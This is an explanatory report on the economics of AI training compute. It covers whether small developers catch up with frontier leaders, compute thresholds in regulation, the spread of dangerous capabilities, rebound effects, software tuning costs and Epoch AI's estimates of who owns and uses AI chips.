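The starting budget doesn't affect this time, but it does affect the date of the peak. Gundlach and colleagues place year 0 in 2017 for a $1,000 budget. For GPT-2, which they say cost $25,000–$50,000 to train in 2019, the peak falls in the early to mid-2020s.

The gap in loss between the leader and the developer on a fixed budget shrinks, but the developer takes longer and longer to match each loss the leader reaches. The developer's effective compute takes 1.93 years to grow as much as the leader's does in one, so it reaches the leader's year-3 loss in year 5.8 and the leader's year-10 loss in year 19.

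Shared hardware progress helps the developer on the fixed budget. Without it, and with the other inputs unchanged, the gap would peak later, after 4.1 years, and would be 0.148 in year 10 instead of 0.088. With the faster rates used for the three investors, and spending growth of about 3.4-fold a year, the gap peaks after 2.3 years and the peak is about a third smaller.

A compiler improvement has much less effect because it happens once, while the other gains compound every year. If everyone's training becomes 1.3 times as fast, both terms in the formula shrink by the same factor:

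1.3^(−0.155) = 0.96

The loss gap is therefore only 4% smaller, whatever the year. Halving it would take a shared speedup of nearly 90-fold.

The timing depends heavily on the scaling law. With an older law, whose exponent is 0.057, the formula puts the peak at about nine years, while Gundlach and colleagues give roughly ten. They argue that such changes affect when the gap closes but not whether it does.

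### What a small gap in loss can hide

A model's loss is only an indirect guide to what it can do, which is what people care about. Gundlach and colleagues defend the measure partly with scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. These scores follow an S-shaped curve as loss falls, so the leader's advantage in scores also grows and then shrinks. The advantage lasts longer on tasks that need several correct answers in a row.

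They also consider an ideal observer who sees how probable each model considered every token of a real text. For the observer to have a 95% chance of correctly identifying the better model, the text must contain, on average,

tokens needed = 2.65 ÷ loss gap

With the gaps above, the number of tokens needed rises from 13 at the peak to 30 in year 10. This fits the claim that the models become harder to tell apart, but an ideal observer would still need only a sentence or two, although a human reader would need more.

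Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that a very small difference in loss can correspond to a large difference in ability. Suppose that one token in every 1,000 is a digit in the answer to a sum. A model that can add is nearly certain of the digit, while one that guesses gives it a probability of 10%. The difference in loss on that token is ln 10, or about 2.3, which averages to only 0.0023 over all tokens. Learning to add would account for about 1% of the peak gap in the Meek Models calculation.

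*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives a real example from OpenAI's loss record. GPT-4's log perplexity was about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. The two models had very different abilities, though their log perplexities differed by about 0.15. OpenAI measured these figures on its own code, so they aren't on the same scale as the losses in the table.

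The same record raises doubts about how soon returns will diminish. Cotra and Denain find that OpenAI's log perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, which is nearly twice the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. If the methods behind this reach everyone, small developers will benefit too, and the Meek Models argument still holds, with faster algorithmic progress. But MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *AI* (2026), a research brief on the paper, suggests that the biggest advantages of huge training budgets may already have arrived, and this suggestion now looks premature.

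Another problem is reinforcement learning, where Gundlach and colleagues write that they are uncertain whether their model holds. The scaling law describes how well a language model predicts a fixed body of human text, which contains a limited amount to learn. Reinforcement learning can teach a language model skills that nobody wrote down, and Kaplan points out that pretraining loss doesn't depend on it. A leader could therefore gain an advantage that doesn't appear in the loss gap.

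Gundlach and colleagues are also cautious about contests. A runner who is 1% faster can win every race, and developers of game-playing systems can look for situations that a rival's system handles badly. A leader whose compute grows exponentially might therefore keep pulling away. They add that returns may diminish again as players approach perfect play, but that is little help in fields such as trading, where nobody knows what perfect play would be.

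### When the gap closes and when it doesn't

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same group, gives a more general answer. It calls a measure of performance "meek" if the gap between the leader and a developer on a fixed budget eventually shrinks to zero, and "mighty" if it doesn't.

Any measure with an upper limit is meek, because both developers approach the same limit. Under mild conditions, a measure without a limit is meek only if it grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. Hardly any measure grows that slowly, because this double logarithm rises only from 3.83 to 4.09 when compute rises a millionfold, from 10^20 to 10^26 operations.

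The same gap in ability can be small on one measure and large on another. With an exponent of 0.155, a leader with 1,000 times the effective compute makes about a third as many errors. Suppose the smaller developer's model fails on 3% of steps and the leader's on 1%. That is a difference of two percentage points, but on a task with 50 steps the smaller developer's model succeeds 22% of the time and the leader's 61%. If both error rates later fall tenfold, the success rates on 50 steps rise to 86% and 95%, but on 500 steps they are again 22% and 61%.

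Fogelson and colleagues apply this to data from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR defines a model's time horizon as how long a person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. The researchers assume that the time horizon of frontier models doubles every seven months. A developer whose spending stays at GPT-4's level follows the same path at 55% of the speed. The table shows both measures, calculated from their figures.

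| Years after GPT-4 | Frontier horizon | Fixed-budget horizon | Frontier success on one-hour tasks | Fixed-budget success on one-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 hours | 0.4 hours | 51% | 29% |
| 5 | 37 hours | 2.6 hours | 96% | 69% |
| 10 | 14,300 hours | 67 hours | over 99.9% | 97% |

By year 10, someone who needs one-hour tasks done would see little difference between the frontier model and others, but someone who needs a multi-year project done would have to use the frontier model. Fogelson and colleagues call such results stylised estimates, not forecasts.

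Better compilers can also widen or narrow the gap between developers, depending on how it is measured. If the trend in horizons comes entirely from effective compute, training everyone's models 1.3 times as fast raises both horizons by about 14%. The gap in hours therefore grows by about 14%, while the gap in loss shrinks by 4%.

Fogelson and colleagues concede that their framework can't handle rewards that depend only on rank, such as a contract that goes to the best model. They use chess to show that the value of more computing power depends on the opponent. A cheap smartphone can now beat the world champion, so a bigger computer adds nothing against people, but it may still help against another chess program.

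They also warn that the gap in a meek measure rises before it falls, and that convergence may take a long time. Small developers may not get the full benefit of new algorithms. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that many improvements save more compute in larger runs. Fogelson and colleagues argue that this effect speeds up the leader's growth but doesn't change which measures eventually converge.

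### Mixed data

Gundlach and colleagues tested their argument on public benchmark scores and found only partial support. To test it for people who run models, they compared the best model priced at $0.50–$1 per million tokens with the best at any price. The gap on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, narrowed quickly. This agrees with a separate calculation in their paper, in which the cost of running a model falls ninefold each year for users. The narrowing gap is weaker evidence about training, because a developer can spend heavily to train a model that is cheap to run.

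They had no compute figures for training, so they used the number of parameters as a rough substitute. By that measure, the gap between small and large models seemed constant or growing. The training formula predicts a peak around 2027 for models with 7 billion parameters, which is consistent with a gap that was still open in 2025. But the gap in MMLU-Pro scores was largest in 2023–24, which the formula didn't predict.

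Both results are weak evidence. Only developers of open models publish parameter counts, and some small models are trained on the answers of larger ones, so part of the compute behind them goes uncounted. Scores on an exam with a maximum also tend to converge, because the best models eventually have no room to improve.

### The falling cost of reaching a fixed threshold

Some AI rules apply only to models trained with more than a set number of operations. The threshold is 10^25 in the EU and 10^26 in California's SB 53. At 40% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour, 10^26 operations cost $139 million. If the price of an operation falls in line with 49% yearly growth in price-performance, that cost drops to $42 million in three years.

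| | Cost of 10^25 operations | Cost of 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Today | $13.9 million | $139 million |
| After 1 year | $9.3 million | $93 million |
| After 2 years | $6.3 million | $63 million |
| After 3 years | $4.2 million | $42 million |
| After 5 years | $1.9 million | $19 million |

Better software also lowers these costs. Raising utilisation from 40% to 50% would cut the $42 million to $34 million. High rents raise costs, and at the October 2026 neocloud price of $2.74 per H100-hour, 10^26 operations would cost $190 million.

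A fixed threshold therefore covers more developers each year. But better algorithms let developers build more capable models without crossing the threshold, so the rule also misses more of the models it might have been meant to cover. A government updating the threshold has to decide what to hold constant. The next table starts from 10^26 operations and uses the growth rates from the cost estimates.

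| What stays constant | Yearly change in the threshold | Threshold after 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of reaching it | 1.49 times higher | 3.3 × 10^26 |
| Size relative to the largest runs | 5 times higher | 1.3 × 10^28 |
| Performance of a model at the threshold | 6 times lower | 4.6 × 10^23 |

A government would have to cut the threshold more than 200-fold in three years to keep covering the same level of performance. A training run at that threshold would then cost about $200,000, so the rule could apply to thousands of companies and universities. If algorithms improved threefold a year instead, the threshold would be 3.7 × 10^24 and the cost about $1.6 million.

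Since June, Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold to 10^25 operations for models from large developers. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that a rule based only on 10^26 operations could miss capable models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He expects the lower threshold to cover more Claude models and to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors. Limiting the rule to large developers would exempt a university that could afford such a run, but also a small company with a dangerous model. McCandlish also wants regulators to consider what models can do and how fast AI is speeding up research.

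### How dangerous capabilities spread

The three-investor example also applies to harmful capabilities, such as finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. The largest developers will probably encounter most of them first, and others will follow as costs fall. Heim and Pilz, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, call the interval a critical period. They want governments to use it to learn from leading developers about the risks and to prepare defences.

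The period could be short. A group with a hundredth of the leader's budget would catch up in 2.1 years at the sixfold algorithmic rate, or 3.1 years at the threefold rate. If the leader publishes the model's parameters or someone steals them, the others don't have to wait. Gundlach and colleagues add that a long period would also be dangerous, because a few organisations could use it to accumulate power.

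Defence is easier if the leaders' advantage lasts. A developer with a better model could find and fix software vulnerabilities before people with weaker models exploit them. Even near a performance ceiling, that developer could run many more copies of its model. But Pilz and colleagues doubt that this would work in every field. In biology, a model that predicts protein structures very well might still not find a cure for a toxin that someone designed with a weaker model.

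Fogelson and colleagues distinguish between harms that require a fixed level of ability and harms that keep growing as ability improves. Once a model can reliably guide a novice through making a weapon, a better one may add little, so the danger spreads to everyone who can reach that level. The speed of an attack and the number of targets an attacker can hit at once have no such limit, so the leaders may keep an advantage in both. Export controls on chips would only delay a rival's access to the first kind of capability, but could maintain a gap in the second.

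Compute thresholds also miss some dangerous models. Tools similar to AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, could help someone design a biological weapon. According to Pilz and colleagues, AlphaFold took only about 10^20 operations to train, a millionth of the 10^26 threshold.

International agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters are also vulnerable to gains in algorithmic efficiency. In the LessWrong discussion of Anthropic's disclosure, backslashN worries about Plan A, a proposal under which developers would publish their algorithmic advances because inspectors would monitor every cluster big enough to use them. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 H100s can do 10^26 operations in 289 days. If algorithms became six times as efficient, the same cluster could achieve the same result in 48 days.

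Nesov replies that it depends on how much compute the most dangerous capabilities need. If Anthropic's Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations and newer methods are three times as efficient, he says, matching it would still take 10^26 operations, and matching the later Fable 5.2 would take more. Another participant concludes that covert projects would be easier than Plan A's designers assumed, so a pause in AI development under the agreement couldn't last as long.

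## Theory when spending responds and gains are not shared

A developer that learns to train a model for 20% less can save the money or train a larger model. Pilz et al. and Gundlach et al. exclude this choice from their basic models by assuming that budgets follow a set path regardless of efficiency. They also assume that every developer gets each improvement at once, although a company that writes a faster kernel can keep it private. If either assumption fails, efficiency gains can favour the developers with the largest budgets.

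### The rebound effect

When cars burn less fuel per mile, people drive more, and part of the expected fuel saving disappears. Economists call the lost part the rebound effect:

rebound = 1 − (actual saving ÷ expected saving)

*The economy-wide rebound effect and U.S. business cycles* (2025) cites a simulation in which energy efficiency improved by 5% across an economy. Energy use fell by only 3.5% in the short run, a rebound of 30%, and by 2.5% in the long run, a rebound of 50%. A rebound above 100% means total use rises, which is called backfire or the Jevons paradox.

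Suppose a better compiler makes training 1.25 times as fast, so that a job of 100,000 chip-hours takes 80,000. If the developer then trains a larger model that uses 90,000 chip-hours, the rebound is 50%. If the larger model uses 110,000, the rebound is 150%.

The size of the rebound depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which buyers increase their use when the price falls by 1%. If the elasticity is constant, an efficiency gain of g multiplies the two quantities as follows:

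operations bought: g^elasticity

spending: g^(elasticity − 1)

Spending therefore rises only if the elasticity is above 1. The table applies this to the 1.25-fold gain, using elasticities for cloud computing from *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (2026).

| Price elasticity | Operations bought | Spending | Rebound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +12% | −11% | 47% |
| 0.63 | +15% | −8% | 60% |
| 0.94 | +23% | −1% | 93% |
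| 1.2 | +31% | +5% | 123% |

The highest figure comes from Amazon's cloud in 2013. Newer studies give lower figures, which would mean that cheaper computing now reduces spending. But all of these figures are for customers renting general-purpose servers, who may respond quite differently from a company training a frontier model.

In an essay prompted by DeepSeek's efficiency, Epoch AI argues that the effect on AI's share of total spending depends on the elasticity of substitution between AI and everything else people buy, which measures how readily buyers switch between them when relative prices change. If it is above 1, AI's share grows as AI gets cheaper, and if it is below 1, the share shrinks. As long as AI is a small part of the economy, this elasticity nearly equals the price elasticity of demand for AI.

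The price elasticity of demand for computing has been both above and below 1. Computing's share of US economic output grew from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1% in 2000, then declined even though chips kept getting cheaper. Epoch AI suggests that markets became saturated, since a second smartphone is of little use to someone who already has one. It expects AI spending to keep growing if AI can do work that people are now paid for, because wages make up about 60% of US output. If AI stalls at the level of a good chatbot, better efficiency would eventually reduce spending.

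So far, spending has risen steeply. According to You, Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million in 2023 to an annual rate of nearly $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026. *AI's compute wars* (Axios, 2026) reports that even the hyperscalers' record investment of nearly $700 billion in 2026 isn't buying enough compute to meet demand.

Falling chip prices can't explain how fast spending on the largest training runs has grown. If that spending grows 3.4-fold a year while chip price-performance improves 1.49-fold, the price elasticity of demand would have to be about 4.1. Including a sixfold yearly gain from algorithms lowers the required elasticity to about 1.55. Even the lower figure assumes that falling costs caused the whole increase, although investors may have paid for much of it because they expected AI to earn more.

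How spending responds matters for concentration because some developers can raise their budgets and others can't. Suppose a company spends $100 million on training and a university spends $1 million, and efficiency improves tenfold for both. With an elasticity of 1.55, the company raises its budget to $355 million. The university, still spending $1 million, can train a model ten times as large as before, but the company's largest run grows from 100 to 355 times the size of the university's. With an elasticity of 0.5, the company would cut its budget to $32 million and the ratio would fall to 32.

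### A developer that maximises profit

Hao and Merrill (2026), in *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, calculate how much a company should spend on training if it wants the highest possible profit. The company chooses the number of parameters n, the number of training tokens d and the number of tokens t that it sells to users. If a dollar buys E operations, then

profit = price × t − (6nd + 2nt) ÷ E

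The two costs are training the model and running it. Running it takes 2 operations per parameter for each token sold. A better model commands a higher price. Quality depends on whichever is scarcer, parameters or training text, so adding only the more plentiful one does not improve the model.

Each potential customer starts paying once the model is good enough for their purposes. In the case Hao and Merrill treat as a reasonable default, demand grows with the logarithm of quality, so each doubling of quality adds the same amount to the price users will pay.

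A better compiler raises E, the number of useful operations a dollar buys. If the company has plenty of text and is limited only by cost, the best number of parameters and the best number of tokens each grow at most in proportion to E. Training operations then grow at most in proportion to E², so training spending, which is operations divided by E, grows at most in proportion to E. If the company has already used all the text it can get, a larger model wouldn't help, so it does the same training and its spending falls in proportion to 1/E.

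| Effect of doubling E | When cost is the limit | When text is the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | up to 2 times | no change |
| Training tokens | up to 2 times | no change |
| Operations | up to 4 times | no change |
| Training spending | up to 2 times | half |

The middle column gives upper limits, and Hao and Merrill think a tighter limit may exist. A simplified version of the problem suggests how much tighter. If a model's value to the company grows as B × ln(n) and training costs k × n² ÷ E, profit is highest when

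k × n² ÷ E = B ÷ 2

The left side is training spending, and the right side doesn't contain E. The company uses the whole efficiency gain to train a larger model and spends the same amount as before, which is a rebound of 100%. In the full model, higher quality also increases sales, so spending rises a little.

The last column probably exaggerates the fall in spending. In the standard Chinchilla scaling law, parameters can partly replace text, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.76 rather than the zero assumed here. A company short of text would therefore still train a somewhat larger model when operations got cheaper.

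Hao and Merrill also compare their limit with actual trends. If algorithms improve threefold a year and hardware improves 1.37-fold, the limit on spending growth is 4.11-fold a year. Because training compute is growing fivefold, they conclude that developers are expanding faster than the default case justifies. But fivefold is the growth in operations, while the limit applies to dollars. Dividing 5 by 1.37 gives spending growth of 3.65-fold, which is within the limit, so the comparison doesn't show overspending unless text has become the constraint.

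The company in this model is a monopolist, which keeps the mathematics manageable but means the model can't show what happens to rivals. If a competitor gets the same compiler, the company might spend more to stay ahead, or less because competition pushes prices down. The model can explain why one developer's budget grows with efficiency, but it can't show whether that developer's share of the market or of all compute grows too.

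Records of past training runs fit the idea of a rebound. In *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising*, Morand, Névéol and Ligozat (2025) estimated the energy used to train 234 models. For 131 of them, they multiplied the reported number of chips by the training time. For the others, they divided the number of operations by 27% of the chips' peak speed. Models trained on more energy-efficient chips took more energy in total, because the training jobs were so much larger. They call this "consistent with rebound effect", but the data don't establish that efficiency caused the growth. Chips and training jobs both advanced over the same decade, so the two would be correlated even if neither had affected the other.

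### When tuning pays for itself

Engineers cost the same whether the code they write runs on a hundred chips or a hundred thousand. Suppose a developer can spend $5 million on tuning its software and save 20% of its compute. At the $330,000 a year that Cottier and colleagues assume for staff, that pays 15 engineers for a year. The effort breaks even when

compute budget = cost of tuning ÷ share saved = $5 million ÷ 0.20 = $25 million

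| Compute budget | Saving | Net gain |
|---|---|---|
| $5.6 million | $1.1 million | −$3.9 million |
| $25 million | $5 million | 0 |
| $100 million | $20 million | $15 million |
| $1 billion | $200 million | $195 million |

The first row is the amount DeepSeek reported for training DeepSeek-V3. The relevant budget includes every run that can use the same code, so a developer with several smaller projects may also exceed $25 million. For the largest spenders, even tiny improvements are worthwhile. A saving of 0.05% on Anthropic's spending in the third quarter of 2026 would have covered the $5 million.

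If the developer with $1 billion keeps its faster kernels private, its largest possible training run grows from 100 to about 124 times that of a rival with $10 million. With yearly gains of 1.49-fold from chips and sixfold from algorithms, the rival needs about five extra weeks to catch up. If only chips improved, it would need nearly seven extra months. The advantage is modest, but the developer can renew it with each new chip, because everyone's old kernels run inefficiently on the new hardware.

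Open software removes the advantage. PyTorch's compiler, XLA and FlashAttention are all free to download, so a developer far below the break-even budget can use work it could never have paid for. If the large developer published its kernels, the rival would save $2 million at almost no cost. Chip sellers have a good reason to publish fast software because it makes their chips more attractive. A company that only trains models has less reason to help its competitors, although outside engineers may improve the code it shares.

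The same arithmetic applies to chip design, but the fixed cost is much larger. As a made-up example, if designing a chip and writing its software cost $2 billion and halved the cost of computing, a company would break even only if it would otherwise have spent $4 billion on computing. This is why only very large buyers design their own chips and avoid paying another designer's profit margin. A chip also has to be manufactured for each user, unlike a published kernel, which anyone can copy. Google now sells its chips to other companies, but it sets the price and can keep part of the saving.

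### The cost of leaving one vendor's software

Kernels written for NVIDIA's programming system don't run directly on Google's chips, and kernels that run on another chip may be slow there. A developer that switches chips has to rewrite and test its kernels, and the first versions will probably reach lower utilisation.

Suppose another vendor's chips cost 30% less for the same peak throughput, but the developer gets only 30% utilisation from them instead of 40%. Its cost per useful operation is then

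0.70 × (40 ÷ 30) = 0.93 of the old cost

Most of the 30% discount has gone. If moving the code costs $5 million, a developer that spends $1 billion a year recovers the money in about four weeks. A developer that spends $10 million a year needs seven and a half years, longer than it is likely to keep the chips. Dependence on one vendor's software therefore makes switching harder for small developers than for large ones. It may also raise the price small developers pay. A threat to leave reportedly won OpenAI its discount from NVIDIA, but such a threat is convincing only from a customer that could leave.

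Compilers can weaken this dependence. XLA generates instructions for several kinds of chip from the same model description, and PyTorch's compiler can produce kernels for both NVIDIA and AMD. Code that relies on these compilers is fairly easy to move between chips. FlashAttention-4 is harder to move because engineers designed it around the strengths and weaknesses of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. A developer that gets more of its speed from such hand-written kernels loses more by switching to another kind of chip.

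AMD nearly tied NVIDIA's B200 on two MLPerf language tests, which suggests that software is a bigger obstacle for rival chips than hardware. The tests measure a chip's performance after engineers have tuned the code, but not what that tuning would cost a developer with a different model.

### How much efficiency is private

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, estimated how far developers differ in algorithmic efficiency. They collected scores on the MMLU-Pro exam for 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and calculated the operations for each from its parameters and training tokens. Then they fitted the equation

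ln(score ÷ (1 − score)) = constant + 0.789 × log₁₀(operations) + period + developer + remainder

The left side is the score in log-odds, a scale that accounts for scores being capped at 100%. Using ten times as many operations adds 0.789, enough to raise a score from 50% to 69%. The period term captures progress that all developers shared, the developer term captures a company's lasting advantage, and the remainder is specific to the individual model.

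Any of these effects can be converted into an equivalent amount of compute:

compute factor = 10^(effect ÷ 0.789)

After allowing for the other terms, models from the last period scored 0.692 higher than those from the first. A developer in early 2023 would therefore have needed 7.5 times as many operations to match a score from late 2024, which is a factor of about 3.4 a year.

Differences between developers were larger. NVIDIA used its compute about 61 times as efficiently as a baseline group of small developers, Microsoft 60.5 times and DeepSeek 2.3 times. Models from the same developer also varied widely. After allowing for size and date, a model at the 90th percentile was 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th.

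The next table splits two changes in log-odds into their causes. One follows the best model in the data, from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5. The other follows the smallest model from a major developer that scores at least 15%, from Google's Flan-UL2 to NVIDIA's Minitron 4B. The parts don't add up exactly to the totals because of rounding.

| Source of the change | Best model | Smallest model scoring 15% |
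|---|---|---|
| Number of operations | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer's own methods | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

At the frontier, operations grew about 5,000-fold, and this growth accounts for the entire improvement. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of frontier performance to compute and conclude that companies and countries are unlikely to stay in the lead without access to more of it. Below the frontier, the operations needed for the 15% score fell 50-fold, and shared and private methods contributed about equally to the reduction.

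Some of these figures are less certain than they look. The study uses an outside estimate of about 4 × 10^27 operations for GPT-4.5, more than four times Epoch AI's figure for GPT-6 Astra. If the true number were a tenth of that, compute's contribution would fall from 2.9 to 2.1, and the odd penalty of 1.3 for the individual model would shrink to 0.5. Compute would still be the main cause. It also remained dominant when the outside estimates were dropped, although this removed many of the largest models from the data.

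The 61-fold difference may partly reflect compute that the study didn't count. NVIDIA made Minitron 4B by cutting down a larger model, and its total excludes the operations used to train the larger one. The estimates for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are too imprecise to show whether the most secretive developers have an advantage. OpenAI's central estimate is about 10, but given the standard error, it could be anywhere from 0.2 to several hundred.

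*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the AI safety research institute MIRI, uses a different method and finds much faster progress. It tracks the model that reached each level of capability with the least compute. By this measure, the compute needed fell 16- to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025. The method selects the most efficient developers and their most successful models, so the estimate includes private methods and luck as well as shared progress. A developer with only the shared methods would progress more slowly.

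Private methods may also matter more at the frontier than they did in early 2025. According to IT之家, Anthropic needed surprisingly little compute for some of its frontier models in 2026 and believes that it trains more efficiently than its competitors, though this is an informed guess because it can't see their data. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing the compute figures hurt the company competitively, which suggests that it considers its efficiency worth hiding.

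All this evidence concerns algorithms and applies to compilers only by analogy. A better compiler doesn't change a model's parameters, training tokens or score, so the regression can't measure its effect. The possible advantage from a better compiler is also much smaller. The four large runs with published figures achieved between 13% and 39% of peak speed overall, a threefold difference, and no compiler can take a chip beyond 100%.

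Even public methods can help large developers more than small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example in which a mixture-of-experts design is as useful as having 1.1 times the compute in a run of 10^20 operations and 4 times the compute in a run of 10^25. FP8 kernels also help large runs more, because they speed up only large matrix multiplications.

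### What lowers the fixed cost for small developers

Small developers still benefit from a lot of public work. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient and better model recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient, for a combined gain of about 44 times in six years. Each run used at most 10^19 operations, which would cost about $14 on an H100 rented at $2 an hour and running at 40% utilisation. Noise and easy test questions make the exact figures uncertain at that scale, but the gains don't require a large budget.

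Renting lets small developers share the cost of tuning. If a cloud company has 100 customers who each spend $1 million, a $5 million tuning effort that saves 20% of that spending saves $20 million. Whether customers get any of the saving depends on competition between providers, and a provider can keep most of it when chips are scarce.

AI-written kernels could lower the cost of tuning. If AI cut the tuning cost from $5 million to $250,000, the break-even budget would fall from $25 million to $1.25 million. Testing the kernels would limit the saving. Large developers would have the same tools, and perhaps better unreleased models to run them, but they would gain less because they could already afford the engineers.

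Training across distant sites could reduce the need for a single large cluster. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, distinguish distributed training, in which one company coordinates several of its own data centres, from decentralised training, in which volunteers or small companies pool their chips with no one in overall control.

In both versions, each site trains a full copy of the model on different data, and the sites combine their changes at intervals. Ordinary training does this after every step, but newer methods can reduce communication as much as 500-fold. Suppose a model has 10 billion parameters at two bytes each, and the sites have connections of one gigabit per second. Sending a full copy takes 160 seconds. If the sites pause to do this after every 38 minutes of training, they wait about 7% of the time. If they did it 500 times as often,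 they would wait 97% of the time.

The start-up Prime Intellect used a 38-minute interval for INTELLECT-1, a model of about 10 billion parameters trained over the internet on chips across several continents. Such models have scored worse than others of their size, but their developers were mainly trying to show that the method works. The method is harder to extend to much larger models because every site needs enough memory for a full copy of the model. Splitting one copy between sites requires much more frequent communication, and Kryś and colleagues regard it as an open question whether similar savings are possible in that case.

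The method also doesn't reduce the number of operations. Kryś and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the main start-ups in the field had raised about $145 million in total. Anthropic now spends that much on compute in less than two days. Large developers can also adopt any improvement. OpenAI and Google have already trained models across several data centres, which helps them get around the power limits at any one site. Kryś and colleagues therefore expect hyperscalers to keep leading.

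Small developers may have better prospects in post-training, which Kryś and colleagues consider particularly suitable for loosely connected chips. During reinforcement learning, many chips can generate a model's attempts at different tasks without constantly exchanging data. For Reflection's Beam, this stage took more than twice as many chip-hours as the main training run, so a growing part of the work may no longer need one tightly connected cluster.

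## Who owns and uses AI chips

Epoch AI estimates that five hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The developers of leading AI models rent many of their chips, and the five developers with the most compute probably used less than half of the world's total. Two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic, have been adding capacity faster than the world as a whole, mainly by spending more.

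The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, so owners outside the top five more than doubled their capacity even though their share fell from 37% to 29%.

### How Epoch AI assigns chips to owners

Companies rarely publish how many chips they buy, so Epoch AI divides each designer's sales among the likely buyers. It assigns TPUs to Google, Trainium chips to Amazon and Huawei's chips to Chinese customers as a group.

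NVIDIA's sales are harder to divide by customer. The company has told investors several times that its largest cloud customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue. Financial analysts have estimated individual customers' shares, including about 9.5% of NVIDIA's total 2024 revenue for Meta. Data-centre products made up 88% of that total, so Meta's share of data-centre revenue was 9.5 ÷ 0.88, or about 11%.

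Epoch AI then compares the result with each company's reported spending on buildings and equipment. If Meta's share of NVIDIA's revenue had stayed at 11% in 2025, NVIDIA would have received a shrinking part of Meta's capital spending during an AI building boom. Epoch AI thought this unlikely, so it raised its estimate to about 13%. It also adjusts for the lower prices that hyperscalers pay. If Meta paid 10% less per chip than the average customer, 13% of the revenue would correspond to 14.4% of the chips.

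Hyperscalers buy a little over half of NVIDIA's chips, but they own 71% of all capacity because Google and Amazon also own the chips they design. By the end of 2025, NVIDIA had sold a little over 13 million H100-equivalents out of a world total of roughly 20 million.

The estimate is weakest for Oracle, because Epoch AI found only one analyst firm's figure for Oracle's purchases, and it covers 2024. For AMD's chips, Epoch AI applies each customer's 2024 share to 2025. It doesn't model smuggling into China, so it probably counts smuggled chips as belonging to someone else. It also can't fully break down the "Other" category, and outside investors may own part of a data centre that it assigns to a technology company.

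H100-equivalents compare chips by their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, which leaves out memory and the links between chips. These omissions can greatly affect estimates of growth. Epoch AI's index of capacity for running AI agents shows the world's total growing 4.6-fold in a year, while peak 8-bit capacity grew 2.6-fold.

Hyperscalers' share of AI chips may not keep rising. In the quarter that ended in January 2026, NVIDIA's sales to other customers grew faster than its sales to hyperscalers. Epoch AI put the five hyperscalers' share of NVIDIA's data-centre revenue at 53% for that quarter, down from over 55% for the past year as a whole.

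### Why the largest users own few chips

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the compute that five developers use for research, training and running their models. SpaceXAI is the former xAI, which SpaceX acquired. The last column shows each developer's median estimate as a share of the sum of the five medians.

| Developer | H100-equivalents used, December 2025 | 90% interval | Share of the five |
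|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 19% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 16% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 10% |
| Total | 6.13 million | – | 100% |

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of this hardware. For example, Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana had chips equivalent to about 470,000 H100s at the end of 2025. These chips count as owned by Amazon and used by Anthropic.

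Google and Meta own far more chips than their AI laboratories use. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world total. Google assigns about half of its machine-learning compute to its cloud business, and Google DeepMind shares the rest with services such as advertising. Meta owned about 2.3 million H100-equivalents but used many of them to choose the posts and advertisements people see. It isn't always clear which uses count as frontier AI, which is one reason the intervals for the two laboratories are so wide.

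The five developers' share of world compute depends on how quickly buyers install their chips. If chips begin running three months after they are sold, about 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025, and the five used 38% of them. If it takes six months, about 12 million were running and the five used 51%. Other users include smaller language-model developers, companies that run open-weight models, and researchers in fields such as biology and robotics.

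Some estimates rest on better evidence than others. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI converts to H100-equivalents using the mix of chips NVIDIA was selling. As a check, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) divides OpenAI's reported cloud spending by typical rental prices. This gives 1.64 million H100-equivalents, close to the 1.74 million in the table.

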